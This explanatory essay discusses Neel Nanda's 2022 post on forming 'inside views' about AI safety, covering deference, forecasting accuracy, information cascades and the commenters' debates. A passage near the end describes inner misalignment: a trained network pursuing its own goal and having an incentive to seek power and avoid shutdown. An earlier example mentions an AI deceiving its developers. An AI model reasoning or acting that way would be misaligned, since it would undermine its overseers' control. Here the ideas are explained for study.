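# Neel Nanda's 2022 post "How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety"

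## What is an inside view, and what did the demand for one do to Nanda?

Neel Nanda, then a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* in February 2022. AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing great harm, and in particular to reduce existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. While Nanda was entering the field, people told him that he needed to "form an inside view", meaning that he should think the questions through for himself. He found this so stressful that he almost gave up on the field. In the essay he recounts what went wrong, sorts out the reasons for thinking independently, and advises others in the same position. He left the case for AI safety's importance to another post.

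The essay was number 47 on Nanda's blog. He also posted it to two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two minutes apart on the evening of 27 February. The Forum's listing gives that date, and a reader had commented by one minute past midnight on the 28th, so Stafforini's online bibliography is wrong to date the Forum copy to 7 March.

Nanda worked at Anthropic on interpretability, research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. He had come there from Cambridge after several research internships, according to Daniel Filan, who supervised one of them and introduced him on the podcast AXRP (2023). Nanda later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had begun running Google DeepMind's interpretability team "by accident".

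The two sites serve overlapping communities. Effective altruism is a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In *Neel Nanda's Quick takes*, Nanda (2025) described its philosophy as thinking about the most effective and leveraged ways to do good, and then acting on them. The rationality community, which grew up around LessWrong, is interested in how to reason well and avoid fooling oneself. Many people have come into AI safety through one of these communities.

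A newcomer who arrived this way met clever people who believed a strange claim that most of the world dismissed, and it was easy to go along with them. In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a careful version of the usual remedy. He thought it sometimes reasonable to believe something on rough, heuristic grounds, provided one is clear with oneself that they are rough. He recommended keeping track of which steps in an argument one has not worked through or is taking on faith. That is a fairly modest request, since a person can meet it while taking many steps on faith, but Nanda heard a much larger one.

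### What Nanda means by the terms

Nanda admits that the concept of an inside view is fuzzy. He roughly defines it as "a clear model and argument in my head" that starts from basic, reasonable beliefs about the world and reaches a conclusion, such as that working on AI safety is important, without deferring to others. People defer when they adopt a belief because someone they judge more reliable holds it. Nanda calls a belief held mainly for that reason an outside view.

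Suppose two students both think that AI could be catastrophic. One has an inside view because she can explain how she expects a catastrophe to happen. The other doesn't have one, but he knows that several researchers he admires are worried. If those researchers changed their minds, his belief would lose its main support, while hers might survive.

Nanda links the idea of an inside view to what rationalists call a gears-level model, an explanation detailed enough to show how each part produces the result. For example, knowing that a bicycle's chain turns the back wheel lets someone predict what will happen when the chain comes off, which they couldn't do if they knew only that pedalling makes bicycles go.

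As good examples of inside-view reasoning about AI, Nanda cites a report by Joseph Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe, Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*, and a talk by Shlegeris, *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. A crux is a claim that would change your conclusion if you changed your mind about it.) All three deal with whether AI safety is a problem. But Nanda applies the idea equally to choosing between research agendas, meaning lines of research and the arguments for why they would reduce risk from AI. A person could work out a detailed case that AI is dangerous and still take someone else's word that interpretability is the best response.

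Shlegeris gave his talk to a student effective altruism group at Stanford in January 2020. He prefaced the transcript by saying that his beliefs about AI risk had shifted over the past year, that he expected to find many of his remarks dumb a year later, and that very few of the ideas were original to him. Nanda still holds the talk up as a good inside view, but when he was starting out he did not allow his own views to be so provisional or so heavily borrowed.

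The terms "inside view" and "outside view" will confuse readers who know the research on forecasting, where they mean something else. In the sense associated with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies how well people predict events, the outside view relies on a base rate, which is how often this sort of thing has happened before. The inside view relies on the particulars of the case. A doctoral student takes the inside view if she predicts her finishing date from her plan of chapters, and the outside view if she asks how long the last twenty students took. The standard advice is to prefer the outside view, because intuition about particulars is, in Nanda's words, "terribly calibrated". In the rationality community, however, Nanda found a general sense that inside views were good and outside views bad, though he also recommends Greg Lewis's *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* as a good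 argument for deferring.

The two usages also classify some cases differently. Someone who looks up a base rate and reasons from it alone has taken the outside view in Tetlock's sense, but because they didn't defer to anyone about the conclusion, it is closer to an inside view in Nanda's sense. Someone who accepts a trusted friend's detailed story about how AI will develop has an inside view in Tetlock's sense, but one closer to an outside view in Nanda's.

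### The dispute over the words

Two readers of the Forum copy took up this problem in the comments. Sam Clarke agreed with nearly everything in the essay but thought "inside view" was a more confusing way of saying "independent impression". An independent impression is what a person would believe from their own evidence and reasoning, before giving any weight to what other people think. The phrase is closer to plain English and avoids confusion with Tetlock's term.

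Nanda agreed that the complaint about jargon was fair but still thought "inside view" captured something extra. He said his inside view is what feels true to him, whereas deferring feels like overriding his own beliefs. This puzzled Clarke, because independent impressions feel true as well. Nanda answered that an inside view feels deeply emotional and tied to how he feels the world to be, while an independent impression feels cold and abstract. He suspected the difference mattered mostly for motivation, one of the four reasons he gives for forming inside views.

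The essay defines an inside view as an argument that does not rest on authority, and this reply in the comments adds conviction as a condition. Many people can follow an argument to its end, find no fault in it, and remain unmoved. Clarke's phrase fits the essay's definition well enough. If conviction is what motivates Nanda to do research, he has a reason to want a separate word for it, though it is not obvious that "inside view" is the right one.

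The essay contains a version of Clarke's distinction anyway. Nanda tries to distinguish between what he believes based on his own reasoning and what he believes all things considered, after giving other people's views their due weight. For example, a person might estimate the chance of some danger at 10% on her own, learn that better-informed people put it much higher, and settle on 30%. Her independent impression is 10% and her all-things-considered view is 30%, and she can report both without contradiction.

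The other reader just posted a link to *Taboo "Outside View"* by Daniel Kokotajlo (2021). Kokotajlo had once been keen on the outside view, but had since noticed that people, including himself, were using the term for many different things. He compiled two lists, from his memory of hundreds of conversations, of what people called the outside view and the inside view. The outside-view list began with the original meaning, reference class forecasting, which estimates the chance of an event from how often similar events have occurred in similar situations. It also included extrapolating trends, deferring to expert surveys or conventional wisdom, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. The inside-view list included gears-level models, subject expertise and vivid imagining. Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of when advanced AI would arrive was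 on both lists.

Part of Kokotajlo's complaint was that a listener cannot tell which of these methods a speaker has used. He was more worried that people who adjust an estimate by gut feeling and call this "the outside view" claim scientific support they don't have. The studies that made the outside view respectable were about reference classes, and he guessed that only about 20% of uses of the phrase still involved one. He therefore asked people to drop both "inside view" and "outside view" and name the method they meant, using replacements such as "deference" and "independent impression".

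Nanda's essay avoids the worst of this because he defines his terms and immediately sets Tetlock's aside, but some of the problem remains. Kokotajlo's lists include deferring to the few people one trusts most on a subject under "inside view", while for Nanda that is a very clear case of an outside view. Late in the essay, Nanda also calls the observation that the vast majority of the world thinks AI safety is nonsense an "outside view". That is an appeal to general opinion, but his definition was about smart people he respects.

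One LessWrong reviewer of Kokotajlo's post objected to dropping the terms, arguing that people misuse "truth" and "capitalism" too, and that the distinction had often improved the reviewer's own judgment. The reviewer thought it would be enough to pause before saying "outside view" and consider whether a more specific term would work. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal very sensible but stood by his stronger one. Another reviewer kept both terms, using "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms. This division is useful, but it leaves out trust in other people, which Nanda's definition depends on.

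### From Cambridge to Anthropic

Nanda began to take AI safety seriously in his final year as an undergraduate. He accepted heuristic arguments, such as that anything smarter than us is scary, but knew little about the work itself. As far as he knew, people at MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit) proved theorems, and some people at the top AI labs did some sort of safety work. He started talking to researchers, which was informative but confusing. Quantitative finance was a safe and easy default that he already knew he would enjoy.

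He heard the message about inside views in this state and turned it into a set of demands on himself. He had to establish conclusively whether AI safety was a real problem and which research directions were useful, so that he could work on the optimal one. He had to do this alone, because it was "bad and low-status" to work on something merely because smart people endorsed it. He also had to finish by graduation, before starting any permanent research position, in case he picked something sub-optimal.

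Together, these demands were nearly impossible to meet. There were many agendas, and smart people held contradictory views of them, so Nanda concluded that most smart people must be getting the question wrong. Yet he required himself, while still a student, to get it right unaided before finishing his degree. He developed what rationalists call an "ugh field", an aversion to a subject that builds up until one avoids thinking about it at all. The subject was already unpleasant because entering AI safety meant learning new skills and choosing between a PhD and industry with no clear path.

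Nanda attributes much of this to himself. He describes himself as an anxious person who is bad at handling uncertainty, and he calls the demands his interpretation of the message. He does not quote the people who advised him, so we can't tell how far their words invited that interpretation. Shlegeris's May 2020 post, published around the time Nanda was starting out, gave a gentler version of the message. Still, advice to stop relying on cleverer people can easily sound like a reproach to someone who relies on them, especially a nervous student.

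The deadline was the first of the demands to give way. After graduating, Nanda realised that he had more flexibility than he had thought, and he took a year out for three AI safety internships in a row. If it went badly he could return to finance in a year or two. He calls this the big update. He had been treating his first step as a commitment for life, and it turned out to be an experiment with a known cost. (The cost was low partly because of who he was. A Cambridge graduate with a lucrative fallback can explore more cheaply than most people.)

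He did mathematical and theoretical safety work at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. At DeepMind he ran machine-learning experiments on fairness and bias, and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley he worked on interpretability. He also took an introductory course on AGI safety and asked every researcher he met for their theory of change, meaning how they expected their research to matter. By then he was collecting and comparing other people's reasoning instead of trying to settle the question alone, and he had some first-hand knowledge of three quite different kinds of work.

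A conversation with a researcher at OpenAI changed Nanda's mind about whether he needed an inside view before starting the work. The researcher had started the job without clear inside views and had formed them gradually, and time spent thinking in a professional research environment had been enough. This is one person's recollection and cannot show that views always form this way, but it is some evidence against Nanda's belief that starting without an inside view was a mistake.

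At the end of the year he had several offers, and he chose to work on interpretability with Chris Olah at Anthropic. He was not sure this was the best option, but it excited him and looked like the best bet, and he expected he could leave within a few months without hard feelings if it was a poor fit. So he had also stopped requiring himself to find the optimal agenda. A few months in, he thought the decision was clearly a great one, though he was judging it early and while working there.

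Nanda was still deferring to others. His views on how interpretability research, and Anthropic's work generally, would reduce risk were getting clearer, but he reports "big holes" where he was confused or relying on others. His account of why AGI is dangerous began as little more than the idea that intelligence is important and smart people were worried. By 2022 it included a mechanism in which training adjusts a neural network step by step towards some objective, and the resulting network may itself be an optimiser with a different objective, which could give it a reason to seek power. He says he was still largely taking on trust that AGI will arrive at all, that deep learning will produce it, that such inner optimisers are real, and that they would have the incentive to seek power.

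His view of timing had a similar structure. He had moved from "if nature did it, so can we" to an estimate of about thirty years until human-level AI, using a comparison with the human brain to work out the computing power required. The estimate assumed that computing power was the main constraint, which he believed because of some heuristic arguments about trends and because lots of smart people believed it. Two years earlier he would have counted such an admission as a failure. In the essay he says that the holes are fine and not much of a handicap in the short term, and that he is "still very confused" after more than a year of full-time safety research.

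## Why form an inside view, and do Nanda's reasons hold up?

Nanda considers four reasons to form an inside view, even if a researcher can do useful work while taking so much on trust. Thinking for yourself might make your beliefs more accurate, which he calls truth-tracking. It might also keep a whole community from making the same mistake, motivate you to do the work, or make you a better researcher. He wants people to be clear about which of these reasons they care about.

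Nanda is "pretty unconvinced" by truth-tracking as a reason to form an inside view. He thinks the benefit to the community is real, but he would spend at most 5% of his effort on it. He considers research quality and motivation really important, though he says the importance of motivation is a fact about his own psychology that may not hold for other people. His final ranking is "motivation > research quality = impact >> community epistemics".

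Nanda doesn't mention truth-tracking by name in that ranking. He may mean it when he says "impact", since he introduces truth-tracking by saying that having an impact is hard and requires true beliefs. But then he would be ranking truth-tracking, a reason he doubts, equally with one he considers really important. Perhaps he only meant that research quality matters because it leads to impact.

### Does thinking for yourself make your beliefs truer?

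Nanda questions why he should form an inside view when it doesn't seem hard to find people who are smarter than him and have thought about the problem for longer. He could just believe what they believe, or average several of their views. On biosecurity, for instance, he happily defers to Greg Lewis.

Lewis also wrote the fuller defence of deferring that Nanda recommends, *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He argues that your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other person who is equally good at judging the question. He imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally reliable and have shared all their arguments about whether a tree is an oak. Adam still thinks it 80% likely and Beatrice 40%. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, since he has no reason to favour either. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because the right answer can't depend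 on which of the two you are.

Lewis argues that averaging still takes account of Adam's own reasons, because they are already reflected in his 80%. If Adam leans back towards his own view after averaging, he counts them twice. Averaging more people's guesses helps further. If the guesses scatter independently around the truth, the typical error shrinks with the square root of their number, so the average of 100 guesses is about ten times as accurate as one guess. Where the others are experts, Lewis says your own judgement adds almost nothing to theirs, just as a sundial adds almost nothing once you have read an atomic clock.

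Nanda made his case more sharply in an August 2022 follow-up post, where he called inside views overrated. He wrote that an inside view feels like how the world is, but many people hold contradictory ones that feel equally compelling, and they can't all be right. He also argued that nobody can work out everything alone. Predicting when advanced AI will arrive requires knowledge of economics, computer hardware, international relations and several other subjects, and he guessed that nobody is close to expert in all of them. He then proposed two crude alternatives. You could list your top five "smart & high-status alignment researchers" and take a majority vote on every question, or pick one of the five at random and believe everything they believe. He didn't think either method was great, but he predicted that either would get closer to the truth than the vast majority of inside views.

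The vote is better than the random pick only to the extent that the five make different mistakes. Suppose each is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Copying one of them makes you right 70% of the time too, while a majority vote is right about 84% of the time if their mistakes are independent. If all five learned the field from the same people and get the same questions wrong, the vote is also right only 70% of the time. Lewis's square-root rule also depends on people making different mistakes. If half the variance in each person's error is common to everyone, averaging any number of people cuts the typical error by less than 30%.

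Experts on AI do share errors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI then made on four mathematics and language tests, and specialists 24.6%. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

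*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran between 2021 and 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did best, along with Steinhardt himself, who drew on his knowledge of the field. In this one case, a person with a good inside view did about as well as a crowd, but he was not a beginner.

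More recent forecasts have a mixed record. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. Two months later, Levent Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, working with Anthropic's model Claude (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). This is only weak evidence of another underestimate, because a 60% chance of success by 2040 is compatible with success in 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on a test of very hard mathematics (40%, against an actual 40.7%) but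 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

Someone who deferred to the experts of 2022 would have inherited their mistake, but might not have done better alone. Lewis says that anyone who wants to dismiss the experts must answer the question "How are you better?", and most people can't. In the 2022 tournament, a sample of educated members of the public did far worse than the participants, scoring at about the 3rd percentile. The median of the participants' forecasts was also clearly more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts. However, individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, which required neither deference nor much of a model. The public sample had presumably not spent months forming inside views on AI, so this isn't a direct test of Nanda's claim, but it does support his claim about beginners.

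I would be a mistake to conclude from this that choosing whom to trust is easy.

A good track record on short-term questions offers little help in deciding whose view of existential risk to adopt. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions that had resolved and their views on long-term risks.

Lewis recognises that the answer can depend on which experts you ask. Someone in the early 1940s who wanted to know whether vastly more powerful explosives were coming would have heard "no" from explosives experts and "yes" from Manhattan Project physicists. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion are theists, perhaps because believers are more likely to enter that field. Nanda's panel of five alignment researchers has the same problem, since people mostly enter alignment research because they think AI is dangerous.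 The panel's vote on whether AI safety matters is therefore almost entirely predictable, though it would be much more informative on a technical question within the field.

Lewis's essay also doesn't support choosing the panel by status. He complained that effective altruists and rationalists already deferred too much to "a small set of people the community anoints as 'thought leaders'", and he wanted them to listen to outside specialists. He also admitted that working out which experts to trust, and how independent they are, starts to resemble forming an inside view. One compromise he suggested is to work out for yourself which considerations bear on a question, and defer to others on how much weight each deserves. So Nanda is probably right that most newcomers won't beat the experts by thinking alone, but they need some understanding of the subject to defer well.

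### What does a community lose when its members copy one another?

Even if your views are less accurate than the best researchers', you won't make exactly the same mistakes. You might notice an idea they have missed or find a hole in a popular argument. Nanda is particularly concerned about information cascades, in which people copy one another's beliefs, so a widely held belief may rest on the evidence of only a few people. In his example, he works on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob is a bit sceptical of Alice alone, but is persuaded when he sees that both she and Nanda believe it. Charlie then sees three people who believe it, even though Nanda and Bob were both relying on others.

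For example, suppose Charlie initially thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, and anyone who investigates it reaches the right answer 70% of the time. After one endorsement, Charlie should put the odds at 7 to 3 in favour, or 70%. Three independent endorsements would raise the odds to 343 to 27, or about 93%. But if Nanda and Bob copied Alice, their endorsements add nothing, and Charlie should stay at 70%.

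Suppose Charlie investigates and his evidence points the other way. If he knows about the copying, his evidence cancels Alice's and leaves him at 50%. If he thinks the three endorsements are independent, he ends up at about 84% and adds his own endorsement. The next person then sees four endorsements and no sign of Charlie's contrary evidence.

Partial deference causes a milder version of the problem. In an example from Lewis, Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's estimate of 80%, while Adam stays at 80%. Charlie's own estimate is 40%. If he averages it with their current estimates, he gets 60% rather than the roughly 53% he would get from all three original estimates, because Adam's opinion counts one and a half times.

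As a remedy, Lewis and Nanda both recommend keeping your independent impression separate from your all-things-considered view. Lewis adds that the independent impression is usually the more helpful one to tell other people. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* described unpublished simulations that illustrate why. People guess a cow's weight in turn, and each announces a blend of their own observation and the crowd's average so far. The more weight they give to the crowd, the more slowly the average approaches the truth, because early guesses keep too much influence. If everyone deferred completely, the average would never move from the first guess. People could avoid this problem by announcing their raw observations and deferring only in private.

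This remedy is easy to apply. Even someone who defers on everything can say so, and that alone would have prevented Charlie's mistake. But saying that you defer doesn't produce new ideas. Lewis points out that if everyone deferred, nobody would find new evidence and the community would stagnate.

Sam Clarke thought Nanda had underrated how much the field benefits when people form inside views. In a comment on the February essay, he said the arguments for the long-term importance of AGI safety had been pretty underdeveloped about two years earlier. Many more people had since published their inside views, and the arguments were now much better. Nanda replied that the total benefit may have been high but was less impressive per person who tried. He thought it more relevant to ask what would be lost if the least enthusiastic people stopped trying. He guessed that a few people produce most of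 the benefit, and that those most willing to give up are the least likely to be among them. Nanda said he wasn't confident in this, and Clarke answered that he was no longer very confident either way.

Nanda's reply is reasonable for an individual who finds the effort miserable. It is weaker as advice to a whole community because, as Nanda's own case suggests, willingness to give up may depend more on anxiety than on talent.

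### Motivation

Nanda puts motivation first because he overthinks things and finds it hard to work on something he doesn't believe in. An inside view can help with this even if it's inaccurate. He says his motivation is fine as long as he tries hard to think for himself, even when he knows he may not be tracking the truth well.

This is believable as a report about Nanda, and he doesn't claim more for it. His own history suggests that motivation can also come from elsewhere, since interpretability excited him before he had a clear account of how it would reduce risk. A person who needs to believe in an agenda to stay motivated also has a reason to avoid evidence against it. Keeping a separate all-things-considered view offers some protection, and Nanda says he relies on that view for big decisions.

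### Does good research need an inside view?

Researchers constantly make small decisions about what to try next and which results to pursue. Nanda argues that to make these well, they need a conceptual framework, including a sense of why the research matters and what is going on. He thinks one of the main reasons mentors are so valuable is that they lend you a framework while you develop your own, and he made absorbing Chris Olah's framework one of his top priorities. He also warns that good research isn't necessarily useful. A pure mathematician needs the same kind of judgement, and some good work in AI safety may do nothing to reduce existential risk.

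Nanda supports the argument with a toy example in which ten good AI safety researchers all believe different things and you have no way of choosing between them. Your all-things-considered view should give each a 10% chance of being right. But he thinks you would get much more done if you picked one at random, fully adopted their views and committed to their research agenda. He concludes that this has much better expected value, even if only one of the ten is right.

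Whether it does depends on how value grows with effort. Suppose exactly one agenda is right, work on the others is worthless, and a share *e* of your effort spent on the right one produces value *e* to the power *a*. If you back one agenda at random, you have a one-in-ten chance of producing a value of 1, so the expected value is 0.1. If you split your effort equally, the right agenda is certain to get a tenth of it, and the value is 0.1 to the power *a*. Backing one agenda is better only when *a* is greater than 1, which means that doubling the effort more than doubles the value:

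| *a* | Back one agenda at random | Split effort equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | about 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

For one person, *a* is probably greater than 1 over the first few years. It takes months to learn an area well enough to contribute, and someone who gave ten agendas about five weeks each would spend the year as a beginner. For the field as a whole, *a* may be less than 1, because the thousandth person on an agenda probably adds less than the tenth. So it can make sense for individuals to specialise while the field spreads people across agendas. Newcomers would produce that spread if they really chose at random rather than all choosing the most admired researcher.

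The example supports working as if a view were true, but it gives you no reason to believe the view, which is still only 10% likely to be right after you pick it. Lewis recommends much the same attitude, saying that a person can pursue an unpopular idea while accepting that it is probably a dead end. But he wonders whether most people can bear to spend a career that way, and whether groundbreaking researchers may have to be overconfident.

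Nanda's August post presented truer beliefs as the obvious reason to form inside views and mentioned research quality only briefly. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had been a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, objected in a long comment. He argued that the reason to form inside views is that they enable better research, and he quoted Nanda's own February essay in support. He thought the debate over whether deferring leads to more accurate beliefs was mostly irrelevant, because researchers are trying to advance knowledge and need a detailed model to do it. Nanda added a note to his post calling the comment excellent and telling readers to read it.

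Shah illustrated this with an example from his earlier writing. Bob wants to enter the field and asks Alice, an expert, what is most valuable to work on. Alice has a detailed picture of how AI could go wrong and what might help, but she has to compress it into a few words: "probably robustness of neural networks" (roughly, making them behave reliably in unfamiliar or hostile conditions). If Bob starts a project straight away, he will probably improve a kind of robustness that Alice didn't have in mind and that doesn't help with alignment.

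Shah thinks Bob should first work out how solving robustness would reduce the risk. Suppose he does, and decides that impact regularisation, which discourages an AI from having large side effects, is more valuable. If Bob had to bet on which of them was right, he should bet on Alice, because she has more experience. But he has to choose what to work on, and without Alice's model he has perhaps a 1% chance of making valuable progress on robustness, compared with perhaps 50% on impact regularisation, which he understands. Progress on robustness is probably not 50 times as valuable, so he should follow his own view.

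Bob could be very sure that Alice is right and still do this. If exactly one of the two directions is useful, and progress on it would be equally valuable whichever it is, he should switch to robustness only if he is more than 98% confident in her. That threshold depends heavily on Shah's illustrative figures. If Bob had a 25% chance of making progress on robustness, it would fall to about 67%. A mentor could easily raise his chances that much, and Shah acknowledges that if Alice were available to mentor Bob, carrying out her agenda would probably have more direct impact than either of his other options. Nanda was in roughly that position, with Olah as his mentor.

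Nanda broadly agreed with Shah and admitted that he had understated the point. He wrote that anyone who wants to lead alignment research should form an inside view, however well it tracks the truth, but can do so on the job or during a PhD. He would give "pretty different advice" to people attempting independent research. He had been writing partly for people still deciding whether to enter the field, including those heading for policy, operations or community building. He had seen a strong push for inside views in those areas too.

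This surprised Shah, who had assumed the post was for researchers. Shah (2021), in *FAQ*, had already distinguished between research leads, who generate agendas, and research helpers, who carry out the projects that leads propose. For the less technical roles Nanda had in mind, Shah now suggested the lower standard of understanding the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to new questions. He thought this was often all people meant when they told others to form an inside view.

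## How does Nanda say to form one, and when is deferring enough?

Nanda recommends that anyone who wants an inside view start with other people's. He suggests finding out how various researchers think AI could go wrong and what might help, then combining the parts you believe and dropping the rest. As a student, he thought he had to work everything out alone. In the essay, he describes downloading other people's models into his head and slowly editing them.

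### Learning how researchers think

Nanda's default question for a researcher is "so, why, concretely, does your research direction reduce existential risk from AI?" He also asks how they disagree most with other researchers, and why they aren't working on a particular alternative. He then repeats the answer in his own words and asks what he got wrong or missed, aiming for a summary the researcher would endorse.

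Nanda finds that paraphrasing someone's argument back to them makes it obvious where you are deferring, because it is awkward to say confused things aloud. Suppose a researcher tells you that interpretability will reduce risk because it could reveal that an AI is deceiving its developers. This sounds sensible, but when you try to repeat it, you realise you don't know what happens after the developers discover the deception. They might retrain the AI, or they might release it anyway because a competitor is about to release theirs. You had assumed that detecting the problem would solve it, mainly because the researcher seemed to think so. Paraphrasing also makes the researcher's job easier, since correcting a summary takes less effort than teaching someone from scratch.

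Summarising a researcher's view back to them only works if you use your own words, because they will approve their own phrases even if you haven't understood them. If you find it hard to summarise on the spot, Nanda suggests writing up the conversation afterwards and sending it to the researcher for comments.

He also looks for the cruxes behind a researcher's choice of what to work on. Some people choose a research direction because they think it is the most important, and others because it suits them or they enjoy it. You can learn a lot about reducing risk by questioning people who chose for importance, but someone who works on interpretability because it's fun may not have a crux about risk at all. Nanda had some background in this kind of conversation. In *About Me*, he lists lesson plans for four workshops based on classes from the Centre for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning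 techniques. One workshop was on having productive disagreements.

Once you know several people's models, you can compare them and see where they differ. You will have to disagree with some of them, and Nanda says that realising he was allowed to, even with very impressive people, changed his thinking a lot. He recommends questioning anything that might be wrong. He roughly estimates that 90% of the time the other person is right and you learn something, and the other 10% of the time they have missed something.

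One commenter on the August follow-up argued that researchers shouldn't begin by absorbing the views of leading figures, because people have new ideas when they know an unusual combination of facts. The commenter quoted the mathematician Richard Hamming's advice to get a problem clear and then refuse to look at anyone's answers until you have thought it through. Nanda's method does include some unaided thinking. In one exercise, you set a timer for an hour and, in a blank document, write out your case for AI safety being the most important problem to work on. If you run out of things to write, you go back over whatever seems confusing or dodgy and add every counter-argument you can think of. If Hamming is right, it would make sense to do this exercise before the conversations as well as after them.

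### Does doing research help?

Nanda thinks people form inside views by going out and doing things, so he suggests spending ten hours on a research question, writing it up, and learning from the criticism. He considers reading and thinking valuable, but tells readers not to "be a monk" who does nothing else.

Rohin Shah had done more or less the opposite. In a comment on Nanda's August 2022 follow-up, *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety*, Shah said he felt he had formed his views by "locking myself in my room for months and meditating on safety". He also read what others had written and talked to fellow junior graduate students, but thought the research he did at the time was mostly irrelevant. He explained that studying how AI systems learn from human feedback naturally gives you a view of that subject and its difficulties, but not necessarily of whether AI threatens humanity.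 You have to sit and think to form a view on that, since nobody can run experiments on AGI.

Nanda replied that his advice might not generalise that well, possibly because he finds it exhausting to shut himself in a room for long. He said that time in the field had exposed him to many perspectives and research agendas. Shah answered that he had got all of that too, by reading and thinking about papers and blog posts, and that the main thing he learned from practice was how to do research.

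Both men learned from other people, so their methods were less different than they sound. Where they differ, Nanda's own experience fits Shah's explanation quite well. After he had done research for more than a year, Nanda's views were becoming clearer on interpretability, his own subject, but he still took much of the wider argument about AGI on trust. Someone deciding whether to enter the field may therefore need more of the monk's approach than Nanda recommends, if they can tolerate it.

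### The spectrum between deferring and understanding

Nanda argues that there is no clear division between thinking for yourself and deferring. You begin by deferring on nearly everything, and gradually work out in more detail where you are deferring and why. His main example is his own explanation of the danger from AGI, which grew from little more than trust in smart people into an argument about inner misalignment.

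In that argument, the training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, searches for a network that scores well, so it is called the base optimiser. If that network itself searches for actions that achieve some goal, it is called a mesa-optimiser and its goal a mesa-objective. Inner misalignment occurs when this goal differs from the one the developers were training for.

For example, suppose developers train a network to find the way out of mazes whose exits are all green. The network might learn to head for green things. It would do perfectly in training but go wrong in a maze with a green wall and a red exit. A capable system with the wrong goal could be much more dangerous, because money, computing power and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal. Such a system would have what Nanda calls an instrumental incentive to seek power, meaning a reason to seek it as a means to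 something else.

Nanda was still taking the main steps on trust, from the arrival of AGI to the incentive to seek power. The argument also doesn't show that a catastrophe would follow, since an AI might seek power and fail. But it is a big improvement on the original version, which was only that smart people are worried. The obvious way to check that is to ask more smart people, whereas with the longer argument you can look for evidence of mesa-optimisers in real networks.

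In a comment on Nanda's post, Shah strongly agreed that inside views lie on a spectrum and gave a similar example. He said he had an inside view on "bio anchors", the brain-comparison method behind Nanda's estimate of when human-level AI will arrive. But he deferred to others on Moore's Law, the long-running trend of computer chips becoming more powerful, and had never examined the data for it.

A set of slides titled *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)* makes the same point with two caricatures. One person understands every step of the argument from first principles. The other believes that AI safety matters because Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, says so, and feels no need to know more. The slides describe both as ridiculous. They don't give an author, date or event, but they are almost certainly Nanda's, because they tell his story in the first person,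 including the search for "one true agenda" before graduating, and much of their wording also appears in his August post. A closing slide headed "Post-Talk" shows that they accompanied a talk.

### Zooming in

The slides and the August post both describe a technique for moving along the spectrum, which Nanda calls zooming in. You break a large, confusing claim into smaller claims, then break those down in turn. Buck Shlegeris had made a similar suggestion in 2020, that when you hear a heuristic argument, you should try to turn it into one that would reach the conclusion if you filled in the missing steps.

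Nanda's example is the claim that it is valuable to work on reducing existential risk from AGI. He divides it into four:

1. AGI will happen in the next 50 years, with a probability above 50%.
2. If people create AGI, by default it will likely want to cause an existential catastrophe.
3. If it exists and wants to do so, it will likely succeed.
4. People can do things today that make this less likely.

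Nanda calls these smaller claims black boxes, because you may not yet know what is inside them. He gives no figures beyond the 50% in the first claim. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, along with the newcomer who holds them:

| Claim | Illustrative probability | The newcomer's basis for it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives within 50 years | 70% | Mostly deference to forecasters |
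| It wants to cause a catastrophe, if it arrives | 60% | Partly deference: she can explain inner misalignment but takes it on trust that it happens |
| It succeeds, if it arrives and wants to | 60% | Mostly her own reasoning |

She estimated each probability assuming that the previous claims are true, so she can multiply them to get 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.25. She thinks every claim is more likely true than false, yet gives only a 25% chance to all three together. Two people could accept all of Nanda's wording and still disagree about the danger by a factor of more than five, because "likely" can describe a wide range of probabilities. If each claim had a probability of 51%, the chance of all three would be 13%, and if each had a probability of 90%, it would be 73%.

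She can also use the table to see where a mistake would matter. Suppose she got her views on the first two claims from the same friend, who is too pessimistic about both, and the right figures are 50% and 40%. The total falls from 25% to 12%, even though her own reasoning about the third claim was fine.

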